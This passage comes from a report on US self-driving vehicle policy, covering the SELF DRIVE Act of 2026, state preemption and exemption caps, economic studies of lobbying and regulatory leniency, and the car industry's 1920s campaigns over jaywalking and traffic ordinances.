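In 2017, carmakers, technology companies and members of both parties wanted a national rule, and the committee vote was unanimous. Any explanation of the later bills that relies only on Musk has to account for this earlier support. Representatives introduced a second SELF DRIVE Act in 2021, which also failed.

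### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft of a third version in January 2026. Its central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The manufacturer would have to describe the car's hardware and software, the conditions in which it can drive, and how it was tested. The manufacturer would also have to explain how the car can do a list of things, including noticing when it has left its permitted conditions, responding to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, stopping safely, and obeying state and local traffic law.

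No official would have to approve the safety case before the car went on the road. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer would certify the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request. The law firm also noted that federal safety standards must be objective, and courts enforce this strictly, but the list of abilities relies on words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". If NHTSA thought a car responded badly to cyclists and the manufacturer disagreed, the agency might struggle to prove a violation.

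The text that Latta introduced on February 5, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would change four more things.

**Manual controls.** Federal standards could not require a car that only software can drive to have controls meant only for a human driver, as long as a passenger can tell it to stop and can then get out. Tesla would no longer need a favorable interpretation of the brake standard for new Cybercabs.

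A state or city could not prohibit a company from making, selling or introducing a self-driving vehicle once the company had developed a safety case. States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, consumer protection and the environment.

A new national crash database would replace the Standing General Order for automated driving systems. Companies would have up to 30 days to report a serious crash, instead of the current 5, and states could not demand their own reports of those crashes. For at least five years, companies would also report the miles their systems had driven each quarter, which NHTSA's crash data now lacks. Driver-assistance systems such as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would stay under the existing order.

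NHTSA could let a company charge passengers during tests of vehicles that do not meet the standards, with limits meant to keep a test from becoming a full launch.

NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to write the rule on safety cases, and it has a long record of missing such deadlines. The clause on state bans, as written, has no matching delay, so a company could develop a safety case, use it to overcome a state's ban, and begin service before the agency had written its rule or read the document.

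Lawyers disagree about how much of California's system the bill would displace, and its text is ambiguous. Sidley predicted in an article that the bill would slice the patchwork of state rules "to tatters", but also noted that the clause covers making, selling and bringing vehicles to market, so states might keep rules for vehicles already in use, including the power to revoke a license. A court would have to decide whether refusing a deployment permit amounts to banning a vehicle's introduction to the market.

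Two days before the first vote, Representative Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee handling the bill, offered a revised text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would add police-reported crashes to the database. It would also protect state laws that ban manufacturers from selling cars directly to the public. Franchised dealers want those laws, but Tesla, which sells directly, has fought them for years, so a bill written to please Musk would probably not have included that protection.

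### Exemption caps

Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed raising the cap of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

| Proposal | Exempt vehicles per manufacturer each year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | 25,000, rising to 100,000 over three years | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| AV START Act, 2017 | 15,000, rising to 80,000 | Approved in committee, no Senate vote |
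| Draft by Representative Brett Guthrie, January 2026 | 90,000 | Part of a wider vehicle safety bill |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | 2,500, unchanged | Approved in subcommittee |

The figures for the 2017 House bill come from Automotive Fleet, and those for 2026 from Sidley. At Guthrie's limit, building the million robotaxis in Musk's pay plan with exemptions would take about 11 years instead of 400:

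1,000,000 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 11 years

Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee. His bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, proposed significant reforms to exemptions, according to the committee's staff memorandum, *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). ITS America's *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026), which covers the version the committee approved on May 21, does not mention the higher cap.

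The same summary lists a provision under which the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, would enforce rules against misleading claims about partly automated cars and could impose penalties. Tesla is unlikely to have wanted this provision, which would be a national version of California's case against the company. A Republican-led committee approved it while Musk and Trump were on good terms.

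### Supporters and opponents

Competing companies support the SELF DRIVE Act. Tesla said it would create "a clear national framework", and Honda also expressed support, according to Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California*. An industry group representing Waymo and other companies pushed for the bill despite resistance from unions, Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) that the bill would prevent a patchwork of state regulations by clarifying who is responsible for what.

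These companies have also spent more on lobbying. Waymo, Tesla and their industry's trade association were due to testify at a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026. Before the hearing, Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) described manufacturers as increasing their efforts in Washington. Jeff Farrah, who runs the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, asked in his testimony (2026) for a comprehensive federal policy in that year's highway bill. Lobbyists for Waymo and Tesla were asking for much the same thing, so preemption of state rules is a poor test of whether Musk gets special treatment.

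The Center for Auto Safety (2026) told the House that the draft bill would eliminate accountability to state and local governments and allow commercial service without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. It also complained that the bill would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already requires and would let manufacturers hide details.

The subcommittee approved the bill on February 10 by 12 votes to 11. Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026), which reported worries about preemption and insufficient data. She still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law. By contrast, the 2017 committee vote was unanimous, though a subcommittee is a smaller body. Few people had used self-driving vehicles in 2017. By 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers in several cities, and states had permit systems that a federal law could displace.

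### Trucks and the highway bill

Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further in Congress. On May 22, 2026, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill. It includes a framework for self-driving trucks and buses based on a bill by Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the framework, but despite the title, only the committee had passed it.

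The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a truck drives at least as safely as a human. Vehicles carrying hazardous materials or schoolchildren would need a human operator on board. Anyone driving or assisting remotely would need the proper license and would have to be in the United States.

The truck bill is stricter than the SELF DRIVE Act because it compares the software with human drivers. It is also more flexible toward the states, since it extends the existing federal power over state truck safety laws to driverless trucks. Under that power, the secretary of transportation reviews a state's rule and can block it if it is stricter than the federal one and either brings no safety benefit or unreasonably burdens commerce. A single presidential appointee would thus decide whether state rules survive,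 so a company with access to the president would have a clear reason to use that access.

Meanwhile, states have kept writing their own rules for autonomous trucks. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that the trucks have met public wariness, pushback and litigation as they move from testing to deployment.

By mid-June 2026 the full House had not voted on the highway bill, and the Energy and Commerce Committee had not agreed on adding the SELF DRIVE Act to it, though the committee's leaders said they would keep trying. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted the Senate's version to cover self-driving vehicles. He said he had heard that the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, wanted trucks included, according to the Miami Herald. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass lapses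 when the next one meets in January 2027.

### A patchwork or a check

Supporters of one federal rule have a good case on trucks and privately owned cars, because these cross state lines. They can also argue that most states lack the engineers to judge driving software, and that states weaken their rules to compete for investment. Uber left San Francisco for Arizona, which had looser rules, within a day of losing its registrations, and the safety board's findings show what Arizona had failed to examine. A strong national standard would have left Uber no looser state to move to.

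That argument depends on a strong federal standard. Yurk (2025) reported in *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill* that members of both parties have complained that NHTSA is too slow in writing national rules for these vehicles. If Congress limited the states first and the agency then missed its deadline, companies would face less supervision than they do now. The new rules would also add to the work of NHTSA's reduced staff.

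Opponents can also argue that separate regulators are harder to influence all at once. Musk's friendship with Trump gives him no power over California's DMV, whose director answers to a Democratic governor. A national rule would move the important decisions to an agency whose head the president can dismiss, making ties to the president more valuable. This would be true for any company and any president, including Google and a Democratic president close to its leaders.

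There are few examples of states acting as a check on Washington, however. California suspended Cruise in 2023, when the Biden administration was also investigating the company, so the state acted faster than federal officials but not against their wishes. The DMV's decision on Tesla's marketing is a better example, because it came while Trump was president and Musk had returned to his favor. But the state had filed that case in 2022, under Biden, and it ended with a change in the marketing's wording.

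Congress could reduce the conflict by having NHTSA regulate the vehicle and letting the states keep issuing permits for service on the road. Bilirakis's text tries to divide authority this way, preserving state authority over how vehicles operate as long as that authority is unrelated to the "design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. California suspended Cruise partly because of how its software behaved after a collision, so under this text a company in the same position could argue that the state was regulating performance. A court might then have to settle the question while the cars were still on the road.

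## What statistical studies find about political connections

Nobody can observe how officials would have treated Uber and Tesla if the companies had lacked political ties. Economists instead compare many companies with and without political connections to see whether regulators treated them differently. The study closest to self-driving vehicles concerns ordinary car recalls. Others cover pollution fines, securities fraud and mergers.

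All of these studies face the problem that companies choose when to seek influence. Toyota had more than 30 lobbyists in 2009, the year before its recalls over unintended acceleration, and General Motors hired two more lobbying firms during its ignition-switch recalls in 2014. A simple comparison might therefore show that companies that lobby have more recalls, even if the lobbying prevented some.

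### Lobbying and car recalls

Singh and Grewal (2023), in *Lobbying and Product Recalls*, examined nine years of data on American car recalls and found that carmakers that lobbied more had fewer recalls. The detailed figures used here come from an earlier version, a chapter of Singh's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect* (2021).

The dissertation follows 14 carmakers, including Tesla, quarterly from 2008 to 2016. They spent $338.55 million on federal lobbying in that time. Singh counted 636 recalls and classed 556 as voluntary and 80 as mandatory. Mandatory recalls were those NHTSA had prompted, usually without a formal order. Singh left out airbags and other suppliers' parts because one bad supplier can cause recalls at many companies at once.

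Singh separated the effect of lobbying from the reasons for it by using an instrumental variable, something that changes how much a company lobbies but has no other connection with its recalls. Singh chose political donations by residents of the counties where a carmaker had its headquarters or factories, excluding donations by carmakers' own employees. The theory was that when residents give more, politicians already have a reason to look after the area, so the company can spend less on lobbyists.

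Singh first predicted each company's quarterly lobbying spending from residents' donations and other known factors, then compared recalls with that prediction instead of actual spending. The prediction should leave out any extra money a company spent because it expected a recall.

Each additional $1 million of lobbying in a quarter went with 2.398 fewer voluntary recalls and 0.644 fewer mandatory ones. Turning those figures upside down gives the lobbying cost of avoiding one recall:

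- voluntary: $1 million ÷ 2.398 ≈ $417,000
- mandatory: $1 million ÷ 0.644 ≈ $1.55 million

The result for mandatory recalls is more relevant to political influence. Both kinds of recall fell, which Singh took as a sign that lobbying had biased NHTSA. If lobbying had only made companies bolder about ignoring defects, the agency would have had more defects to pursue, and its share of recalls should have risen.

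There is some direct evidence that carmakers saw recalls as negotiable. Toyota listed its "wins" in Washington in an internal document from July 2009, which a congressional report later quoted. They included delays to safety rules and a negotiated equipment recall on the Camry that Toyota thought had saved it $100 million.

Singh's estimate nevertheless has serious weaknesses because its instrument, residents' donations, predicts lobbying only weakly. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was about 5.3, while economists commonly want at least 10. A weak instrument can bias the estimate toward the result of the simple comparison that the method was meant to replace, and it can make the stated margin of error too small.

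Singh supposes that residents' donations persuade politicians to look after a carmaker. If so, those politicians might also press NHTSA on its behalf. The donations would then affect recalls other than through the company's lobbying, which would make them invalid as an instrument.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. The average carmaker spent about $672,000 a quarter on lobbying, so by Singh's estimate it avoided about 1.6 voluntary recalls a quarter. It had about 1.1, so without lobbying it would have had roughly two and a half times as many. Ford spent $7.86 million in the last quarter of 2013, which would imply about 19 avoided recalls, more than any company in the data had in a quarter.

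### What an avoided recall is worth

Singh reports that 919 recalls cost the industry almost $22.1 billion in 2016. A comparison with the price of avoiding one makes lobbying look like an extraordinary investment:

$22.1 billion ÷ 919 ≈ $24 million per recall

$24 million ÷ $417,000 ≈ 58

A company would seem to save $58 for every dollar it spent, but Singh's own figure is about $30. That figure is based on the study's average recall of 247,305 vehicles, which would cost about $12 million at a conservative $50 each.

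Both figures probably overstate the return. Very large recalls pull up the $24 million average, and in 2016 NHTSA greatly expanded the recall of Takata airbags, which Singh's analysis leaves out. Lobbyists are also most likely to succeed where the evidence of a defect is doubtful or the danger is minor, and those recalls may be cheaper than average.

Avoiding a recall may only postpone it. The defect is still in the cars, and the company may have to repair them later, after more crashes and lawsuits. Singh makes a similar point about long-term costs.

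Carmakers' spending gives another reason for doubt. If lobbying returned even $30 for each dollar, carmakers would have a strong reason to spend more until the return fell. Yet in half of the quarters Singh studied, a carmaker spent $250,000 or less.

### Medical devices and press coverage

Giannetti and Srinivasan (2022), in *Corporate lobbying and product recalls*, studied 86 American makers of medical devices from 2005 to 2018 and found that those that lobbied more put less emphasis on product safety and later had more recalls. They argue that lobbying can make it easier for a company to get its products approved, and that the company then grows complacent.

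The two results can both be right, because the regulators have different powers. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, so lobbying can help a weak product reach the market, where its faults then lead to recalls. American carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval, so they have more reason to use their influence when NHTSA is deciding whether a defect needs a recall.

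The maker of a car without pedals may need an exemption before selling it. If officials grant exemptions too easily, recalls could eventually increase. A low number of recalls at Tesla or Zoox could mean that the cars are safe or that officials have been lenient about defects.

Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, followed 22 carmakers from June 2009 to December 2020 and found that more news about safety led to more voluntary recalls, especially when the news was negative. Singh and Grewal found that media coverage weakened the effect of lobbying.

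Press coverage also discourages lobbying. Kim, Welbourne Eleazar and Lee (2024), in *The influence of media scrutiny on firms' strategic eschewal of lobbying*, argue that companies hold back from lobbying when the press might accuse them of putting money before safety. Their data cover 3,747 recalls between 2008 and 2022. In the quarter after bad press about a recall, a carmaker was less likely to lobby on recall issues, according to Newswise's *When Media Attention Gets Hot, Companies Often Cut Back on Lobbying*. In interviews, lobbyists and others in the industry told the researchers that they step back from lobbying when coverage turns against them.

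These findings suggest another explanation for Singh's result. If bad press makes a company both recall more cars and lobby less, low lobbying will coincide with high recalls even if lobbying doesn't influence officials. A strong instrument would remove this bias, but Singh's is weak.

### Close elections and pollution fines

A cleaner method compares companies that donated to candidates who barely won seats in Congress with companies that donated to candidates who barely lost. Luck plays a large part in such close elections, so the two groups should be alike on average, except that one now has a connection to a member of Congress. Any later difference in how regulators treat the two groups is probably due to that connection. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because researchers look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the line between losing and winning.

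Heitz, Wang and Wang used this idea to study how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the Clean Air Act in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*. They collected records of donations that companies made between 1980 and 2010 through political action committees, which can give candidates limited sums. For races decided by less than five percentage points, they calculated the share of each company's candidates who won.

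Companies with more winners were no less likely to face an EPA investigation in the following year. But they received fewer penalties and paid smaller fines. A typical increase in the share of winners (one standard deviation, or about 32 percentage points) went with fines about 4.4 percent lower. The same estimate implies a larger gap between a company whose candidates all won and one whose candidates all lost:

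1 − e^(−0.1387) ≈ 13 percent

Heitz and colleagues found no clear difference in pollution at air monitors within two miles of the companies' plants, so cleaner factories do not explain the lower fines. Connections helped more when the politician sat on a committee that funded or oversaw the agency, or when the company was one of the politician's largest donors. A company's penalties and fines rose again after politicians it had supported lost their seats. The researchers call this last finding suggestive because it does not rest on the same close-race comparison.

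The finding about investigations is weaker than it looks because the EPA's count includes scheduled inspections and requests for information, where officials have less room to show favor. The researchers could not separate out the investigations that staff chose to open, and those might have shown a difference.

Still, the pattern matches the prediction by Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety that NHTSA's investigations might continue under Trump but lead to fewer recalls.

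### Executives' donations and securities fraud

In *Negation of Sanctions*, Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2023) examined whether political donations protect executives personally. They studied 522 executives whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of fraud, and compared those accused of similar offenses. They added each executive's own donations to those of the company's political action committee.

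Each extra $10,000 a year in donations was associated with 53 fewer days of being banned from running a public company, a 2.67-percentage-point lower chance of a criminal investigation, and, for those whom prosecutors pursued, 89 fewer days in prison. Donations from company committees accounted for most of the effect.

Fulmer and colleagues found two ways in which political donations might lead to lighter penalties. Donations were associated with longer cases, which the SEC tends to close with lighter penalties or none, and with tighter resources at the enforcing agencies. At NHTSA, too, slow investigations and a smaller staff could result from political influence. But a wealthy company may also hire lawyers who can prolong a case, and the study can only partly control for that.

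Executives seem to donate more to politicians when they may need help. In *Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Cao, Naughton, Rogo and Zhang report that chief executives' personal donations rose by 88.9 percent in the years when their companies were misreporting their accounts. The increase began in the first year of the misconduct, and the extra money went mainly to candidates for the House of Representatives. Among companies that the SEC later pursued, chief executives who had given more were less likely to be sued themselves.

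The same researchers found no detectable increase in donations to presidential candidates. Much of Musk's giving, by contrast, helped elect a president. He may have wanted broader policy changes than relief from one case, or he may simply have agreed with Trump. The legal cap on gifts to a candidate would also make a presidential campaign a poor investment for an ordinary executive, but Musk gave through super PACs, which have no such cap.

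### Personal ties to a president

Research on antitrust cases offers the nearest comparison to a friendship with the president. In ProMarket, Liu and Stanfield describe a study of mergers from 2000 to 2016, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. They counted a company as connected if one of its directors had worked with the president or had belonged to the same club, charity or other organization when he did. Regulators were 17 percent less likely to challenge mergers by connected companies.

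They also found that ties to officials at the antitrust agencies helped only if the company also had a tie to the president. If vehicle regulation works the same way, a carmaker's ties to NHTSA would matter less than its ties to the White House. Regulators were also 3 percent more likely to challenge mergers by rivals of connected companies, and 9 percent more likely when a company had ties to someone the president had beaten in a primary election. If NHTSA behaved the same way, Waymo would have some reason to worry.

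However, friendships are not random, and directors who move in the same circles as a future president may also run larger companies with better lawyers. Liu and Stanfield used close primary elections to test whether connections raised share prices, but they describe no similar test for the merger results.

*Surprise election for Trump connections* (Child, Massoud and colleagues, 2021) uses a better natural experiment. Trump had never held office and few people expected him to win in 2016, so companies that had dealt with him as a businessman gained ties to a president without having sought them. After his inauguration, these companies won more government contracts and faced fewer unfavorable regulatory actions. MSUToday reports that they were 7 percent less likely than others to make a payment to regulators, and that the researchers traced ties between Trump and more than 60 large companies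 back to 1980.

Companies connected to Trump might have done better because they and the government understood each other better, Massoud said in Melbourne Business School's *Firms linked to Trump have benefited since his election, research shows*, adding that the study made "no suggestion of cronyism or lack thereof". The study is persuasive because it measures ties that companies had by accident, but this limits what it can show about Musk, who deliberately built his ties in 2024.

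### What share prices can show

An event study uses stock prices to estimate what a political connection is worth to a company. Researchers work out how the company's shares usually move with the whole market, then subtract the expected move on the day of some news from the actual move. The difference is called the abnormal return, and the news may explain it. According to *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value*, a study of the 2016 election, the method requires that investors process information efficiently, that researchers know fairly exactly when investors' expectations changed, and that nothing else important happens to the company at the same time.

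Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, applied the method to executives whom six administrations appointed to senior Defense Department posts. Shares in the executives' former companies gained about 0.8 percent more than expected. Luechinger and Moser noted that earlier studies had conflicted, finding no gain for companies with ties to Vice President Dick Cheney but a large one for those with ties to Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner.

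Investors often see an appointment coming, which makes its effect look too small. Koch, Luechinger and Moser, in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, corrected for this by using betting odds on who would join the Trump and Biden cabinets. If the odds of an appointment rise from 60 to 100 percent and the shares gain 1 percent, then that gain reflects only 40 points of probability:

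1 percent ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 percent

Tesla's shares made two very large moves on political news. They rose 14.8 percent on November 6, 2024, the day after Trump's election, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 2.5 percent. On June 5, 2025, as Musk and Trump quarreled in public, they fell 14.3 percent, while the index fell 0.5 percent. If Tesla's shares normally move about twice as much as the market, the abnormal returns were:

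- November 6, 2024: 14.8 − (2 × 2.5) = 9.8 percent
- June 5, 2025: −14.3 − (2 × −0.5) = −13.3 percent

Both moves were more than ten times the average gain on a Defense Department appointment, and they went in opposite directions, as one would expect if investors valued the friendship. Schabus's *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth*, an earlier version of the study of Trump's business ties, likewise reported that companies lost value when they later lost their connections to his administration.

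It is much harder to tell what investors expected from Musk's friendship with Trump. Trump's election changed expectations about tariffs, taxes and electric-car subsidies as well as safety rules, and Musk had said that ending the subsidies would hurt Tesla's competitors more than Tesla. The June quarrel is better evidence about the relationship itself, since there was no election or new law that day. But investors may have feared that Trump would punish Tesla, not that he would stop favoring it.

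The size of the June fall also makes relief from penalties an unlikely explanation by itself. Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value that day. The Senate aides' generous estimate of the penalties that all of Musk's companies might avoid was $2.37 billion:

$150 billion ÷ $2.37 billion ≈ 63

Investors were probably thinking of larger things, such as permission to run robotaxis across the country, or whether customers would keep buying Tesla's cars.

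Share prices reflect what investors expect officials to do, and investors can be wrong. Houston and Ferris (2015), in *Does the revolving door swing both ways?*, found that companies that hired former politicians did unusually well in the long run, but companies whose managers went into politics did not. This finding gives little reason to think that Musk's months in government were bound to benefit Tesla.

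### From averages to one executive

These studies measure ties that differ from Musk's in ways that matter.

| Study | Tie it measures | How Musk's case differs |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Spending on lobbyists | He worked inside the government |
| Heitz and colleagues | Company donations to members of Congress | His main tie was to the president, who can replace the head of NHTSA |
| Fulmer and colleagues | Donations by accused executives and their companies | He gave hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly through super PACs |
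| Liu and Stanfield | Directors' past contact with the president | His tie was recent, public and unstable |
| Luechinger and Moser | Executives who took senior Defense Department jobs | He kept running his company while in government |

Some differences between Musk's case and these studies suggest a larger effect for Musk. He donated far more than the donors studied, had direct access to the president and kept his stake in Tesla. Other differences suggest a smaller effect. Criminal law barred him from working on Tesla's cases while he was in office, and reporters watched Tesla closely. Singh and Grewal found that lobbying had less effect under close press attention.

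Estimates based on ordinary lobbying budgets are meaningless at the scale of Musk's political spending. His $486 million for the 2026 elections exceeds what the 14 carmakers in Singh's study spent on lobbying in nine years. At $417,000 per recall, that sum would prevent more than 1,100 voluntary recalls, about twice the number in the whole study.

Tesla's own record is too short for the same kind of test. Suppose that a friendship with the president made NHTSA 17 percent less likely to secure a recall or other fix, the same reduction that Liu and Stanfield found for merger challenges. In the inspector general's 2011 sample, about 52 percent of investigations ended in a fix, so the rate for a favored company would be about 43 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, a researcher would need this many closed investigations of favored companies, and as many of others:

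(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.43 × 0.57) ÷ (0.52 − 0.43)² ≈ 480

NHTSA opened fewer than 40 investigations of all companies in the first 11 months of 2025. Even if the agency investigated only Tesla, it would take more than a decade at that rate before the company's results could show an effect of that size.

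## How automakers shaped street and highway policy, 1920s to 1950s

Three American episodes left records of a kind that nobody has yet produced about Tesla, including drafts of speeches, the transcript of a closed hearing and an admission made three decades after the events. In the 1920s, car dealers and motor clubs helped write the rules that moved pedestrians out of the roadway. From the late 1930s, General Motors (GM) and its business partners invested in companies that ran city transit. In the 1950s, GM's president became secretary of defense, and a GM director led President Eisenhower's committee on highways.

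### Cincinnati's vote on speed governors

Around 1910, Americans walked, sold goods and played in city streets, and most judges defended their right to do so. Historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) describes how cars upset this arrangement. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of the people killed in city traffic were pedestrians.

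Many people wanted to restrict cars, but low speed limits were almost impossible to enforce, so some proposed governors, devices that mechanically limit a car's speed. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring a governor that shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. In a national survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs favored governors and 161 opposed them.

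Cincinnati's car businesses paid for a large campaign against the ordinance. Opponents bought full-page newspaper advertisements, while supporters bought quarter pages, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. Opponents warned that the ordinance would wall off the city by keeping out any visiting car without a governor. Voters rejected it by about seven to one.

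Norton argues that the petition frightened the industry into a longer campaign to change what people thought streets were for. Falling car sales in 1923 and 1924 gave the industry another motive, according to a 2009 review of Norton's later book in Automobile and American Life, a historian's blog.

The industry's easy win in Cincinnati's popular vote complicates Norton's wider argument, made in Planetizen (2024), that it could not turn to democratic processes for relief because pedestrians far outnumbered drivers. The industry's larger budget probably helped, but the seven-to-one margin suggests that many people who did not own cars also disliked the ordinance.

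### A car dealer's ordinance for Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, the car industry wrote traffic rules through the Los Angeles Traffic Commission. Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don't Walk* (2025) explains that the commission was a private club of businessmen, most of them in the car trade. Its president, Paul Hoffman, sold Studebaker cars in the city. Electric railways also had representatives on the commission. It drew up road plans as well, and its 1924 plan proposed turning the city's "ill-arranged" streets into a system of traffic arteries (Los Angeles Traffic Commission, 1924).

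In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a former English teacher who was writing a Harvard doctoral thesis on city traffic. He submitted a draft ordinance to the city on October 8. The city council approved it in November with some changes, and it took effect on January 24, 1925.

McClintock's draft reserved roadways mainly for vehicles and streetcars, except at crosswalks and safety zones. In business districts, "no pedestrian shall cross a roadway other than by a crosswalk". At crossings without a signal, a pedestrian could raise a hand to make drivers stop. The Los Angeles Times reported that nobody was hurt when this rule took effect, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

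Los Angeles had tried to control pedestrians before, but they had mostly ignored the rules. The Automobile Club of Southern California had paid for signs that prohibited "jay walking" by order of the police, though the traffic code did not contain the term. This time the club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it ran a publicity campaign. In the campaign's last week, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks about the new rules. The police then whistled at offenders instead of fining them, so that onlookers would laugh. E. B. Lefferts, who ran the club's campaign, thought ridicule worked better than any other method.

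"I claim no altruism whatsoever for that early interest," Hoffman told traffic professionals in 1956, adding that he had been in the automobile business. His statement is rare, clear evidence of intent, which Carpenter and Moss require, among other things, for a claim of regulatory capture.

By paying McClintock, Hoffman obtained a proposal that council members could treat as the work of an independent expert rather than a car salesman. Studebaker later endowed the first national institute of traffic engineering and made McClintock its director, so the car industry paid one of the country's best-known traffic experts both before and after the ordinance passed. McClintock may have believed everything he wrote, since a researcher who studied congested streets in 1924 could reasonably conclude that they needed more order. But the industry had chosen the expert who advised the council, and pedestrians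 had no expert to represent them.

### Crash statistics and a motor club official in Washington

Carmakers also tried to influence how newspapers reported crashes. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, sent newspapers blank accident forms in 1924. It compiled the completed forms, decided who had been at fault and sent the results back as statistics. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, the carmaker who promoted the service, was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents.

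Norton searched five major newspapers and found 124 articles from 1924 that used "jaywalker" or a variant, compared with 119 from all the years through 1922. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, suspected that the auto industry was blaming pedestrians to hide its own failings.

NHTSA also depends on companies for much of its information about crashes, but unlike the carmakers' news service, it can issue fines and publishes data.

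In 1925 the commissioners of Washington, D.C., gave an industry figure direct power over street rules. They appointed M. O. Eldridge, an executive of the American Automobile Association (AAA), as traffic director, despite warnings that he might see only the driver's side. Eldridge wanted the police to force pedestrians back to the curb. While he was on vacation, his deputy, I. C. Moller, said publicly that the department's job was to protect people, not humiliate them. Eldridge then stopped using the word "jaywalker" officially but ordered arrests. The police soon arrested 83 people, and a judge made those who came to court join a "Careful Walkers' Club" before releasing them.

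Moller's objection shows that an industry appointee does not necessarily control everyone in an agency, though in this case the appointee's policy largely prevailed.

### Hoover's conference and the model ordinance

Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover held a national conference on street safety in December 1924 at the headquarters of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. More than 900 people attended, according to Transportation History's *1924* (2021).

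Hoover changed his message after meetings and memos with car industry representatives. Breakfast on Bikes' *Hoover's Conference on Street and Highway Safety Marked a Pivot* (2024), a blog post that quotes Norton, compares Hoover's draft with the speech he gave. The draft described a moving car as "a tremendous and deadly instrument of power" and said Hoover approached the subject largely in terms of pedestrians. In the speech, he called the car a complete necessity and blamed a reckless minority of drivers.

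Hoover's speech as published by the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924) is less one-sided than this comparison suggests. The industry got him to soften his language about cars, but he still said that at least 65 percent of the people using streets and roads at any moment were on foot, and that streets belonged "to all the people and to no one special class".

Nine national associations helped the Commerce Department organize and pay for the conference, including AAA and the carmakers' chamber of commerce as well as railway and insurance groups and the National Safety Council. A motor club leader, the president of the automotive engineers' society and Graham, a car company vice president, each chaired one of the eight committees that prepared recommendations. Graham's committee handled public relations. The industry therefore had a strong position at the conference but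 did not control it.

The delegates recommended tests for new drivers, mandatory suspension of licenses for serious offenses, accident reporting and better brakes. But they also wanted a "minimum of restrictive laws", and said that cities should require pedestrians to cross only at designated places. They wanted each state to forbid its cities to set a speed limit below 15 miles an hour. In 1906 the typical state limit in cities had been ten miles an hour, and local authorities had often set lower ones. The proposed ban on lower city limits was an early form of the preemption that self-driving companies now want from Congress.

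In 1927 and 1928, a committee led by a Cadillac salesman drafted a model traffic ordinance, and the Commerce Department published it. Norton calls it an adaptation of the Los Angeles law. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance* (1930) says the committee analyzed the ordinances of 100 cities and towns. Both could be true, because the Automobile Club of Southern California did much of the staff work.

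The 1930 version was milder than the Los Angeles law. Drivers had to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks where no police officer or signal controlled traffic. Pedestrians could cross elsewhere but had to yield to vehicles. It offered a ban on crossing between signals only as an alternative for cities where public opinion would support it. The drafters evidently thought many cities would refuse the stricter rule.

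Hoover's department could not make anyone adopt the model, so motor clubs campaigned for it locally. More than 3,000 municipalities received copies, according to *Unified Rules*, a 1929 newspaper report. Twenty-three cities outside California had adopted all or part of it by late 1930, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had put versions into state law. Drafting the text gave the industry influence even though it did not control the final decision, because a small city with no traffic expert could copy a finished ordinance with the federal government's name on it.

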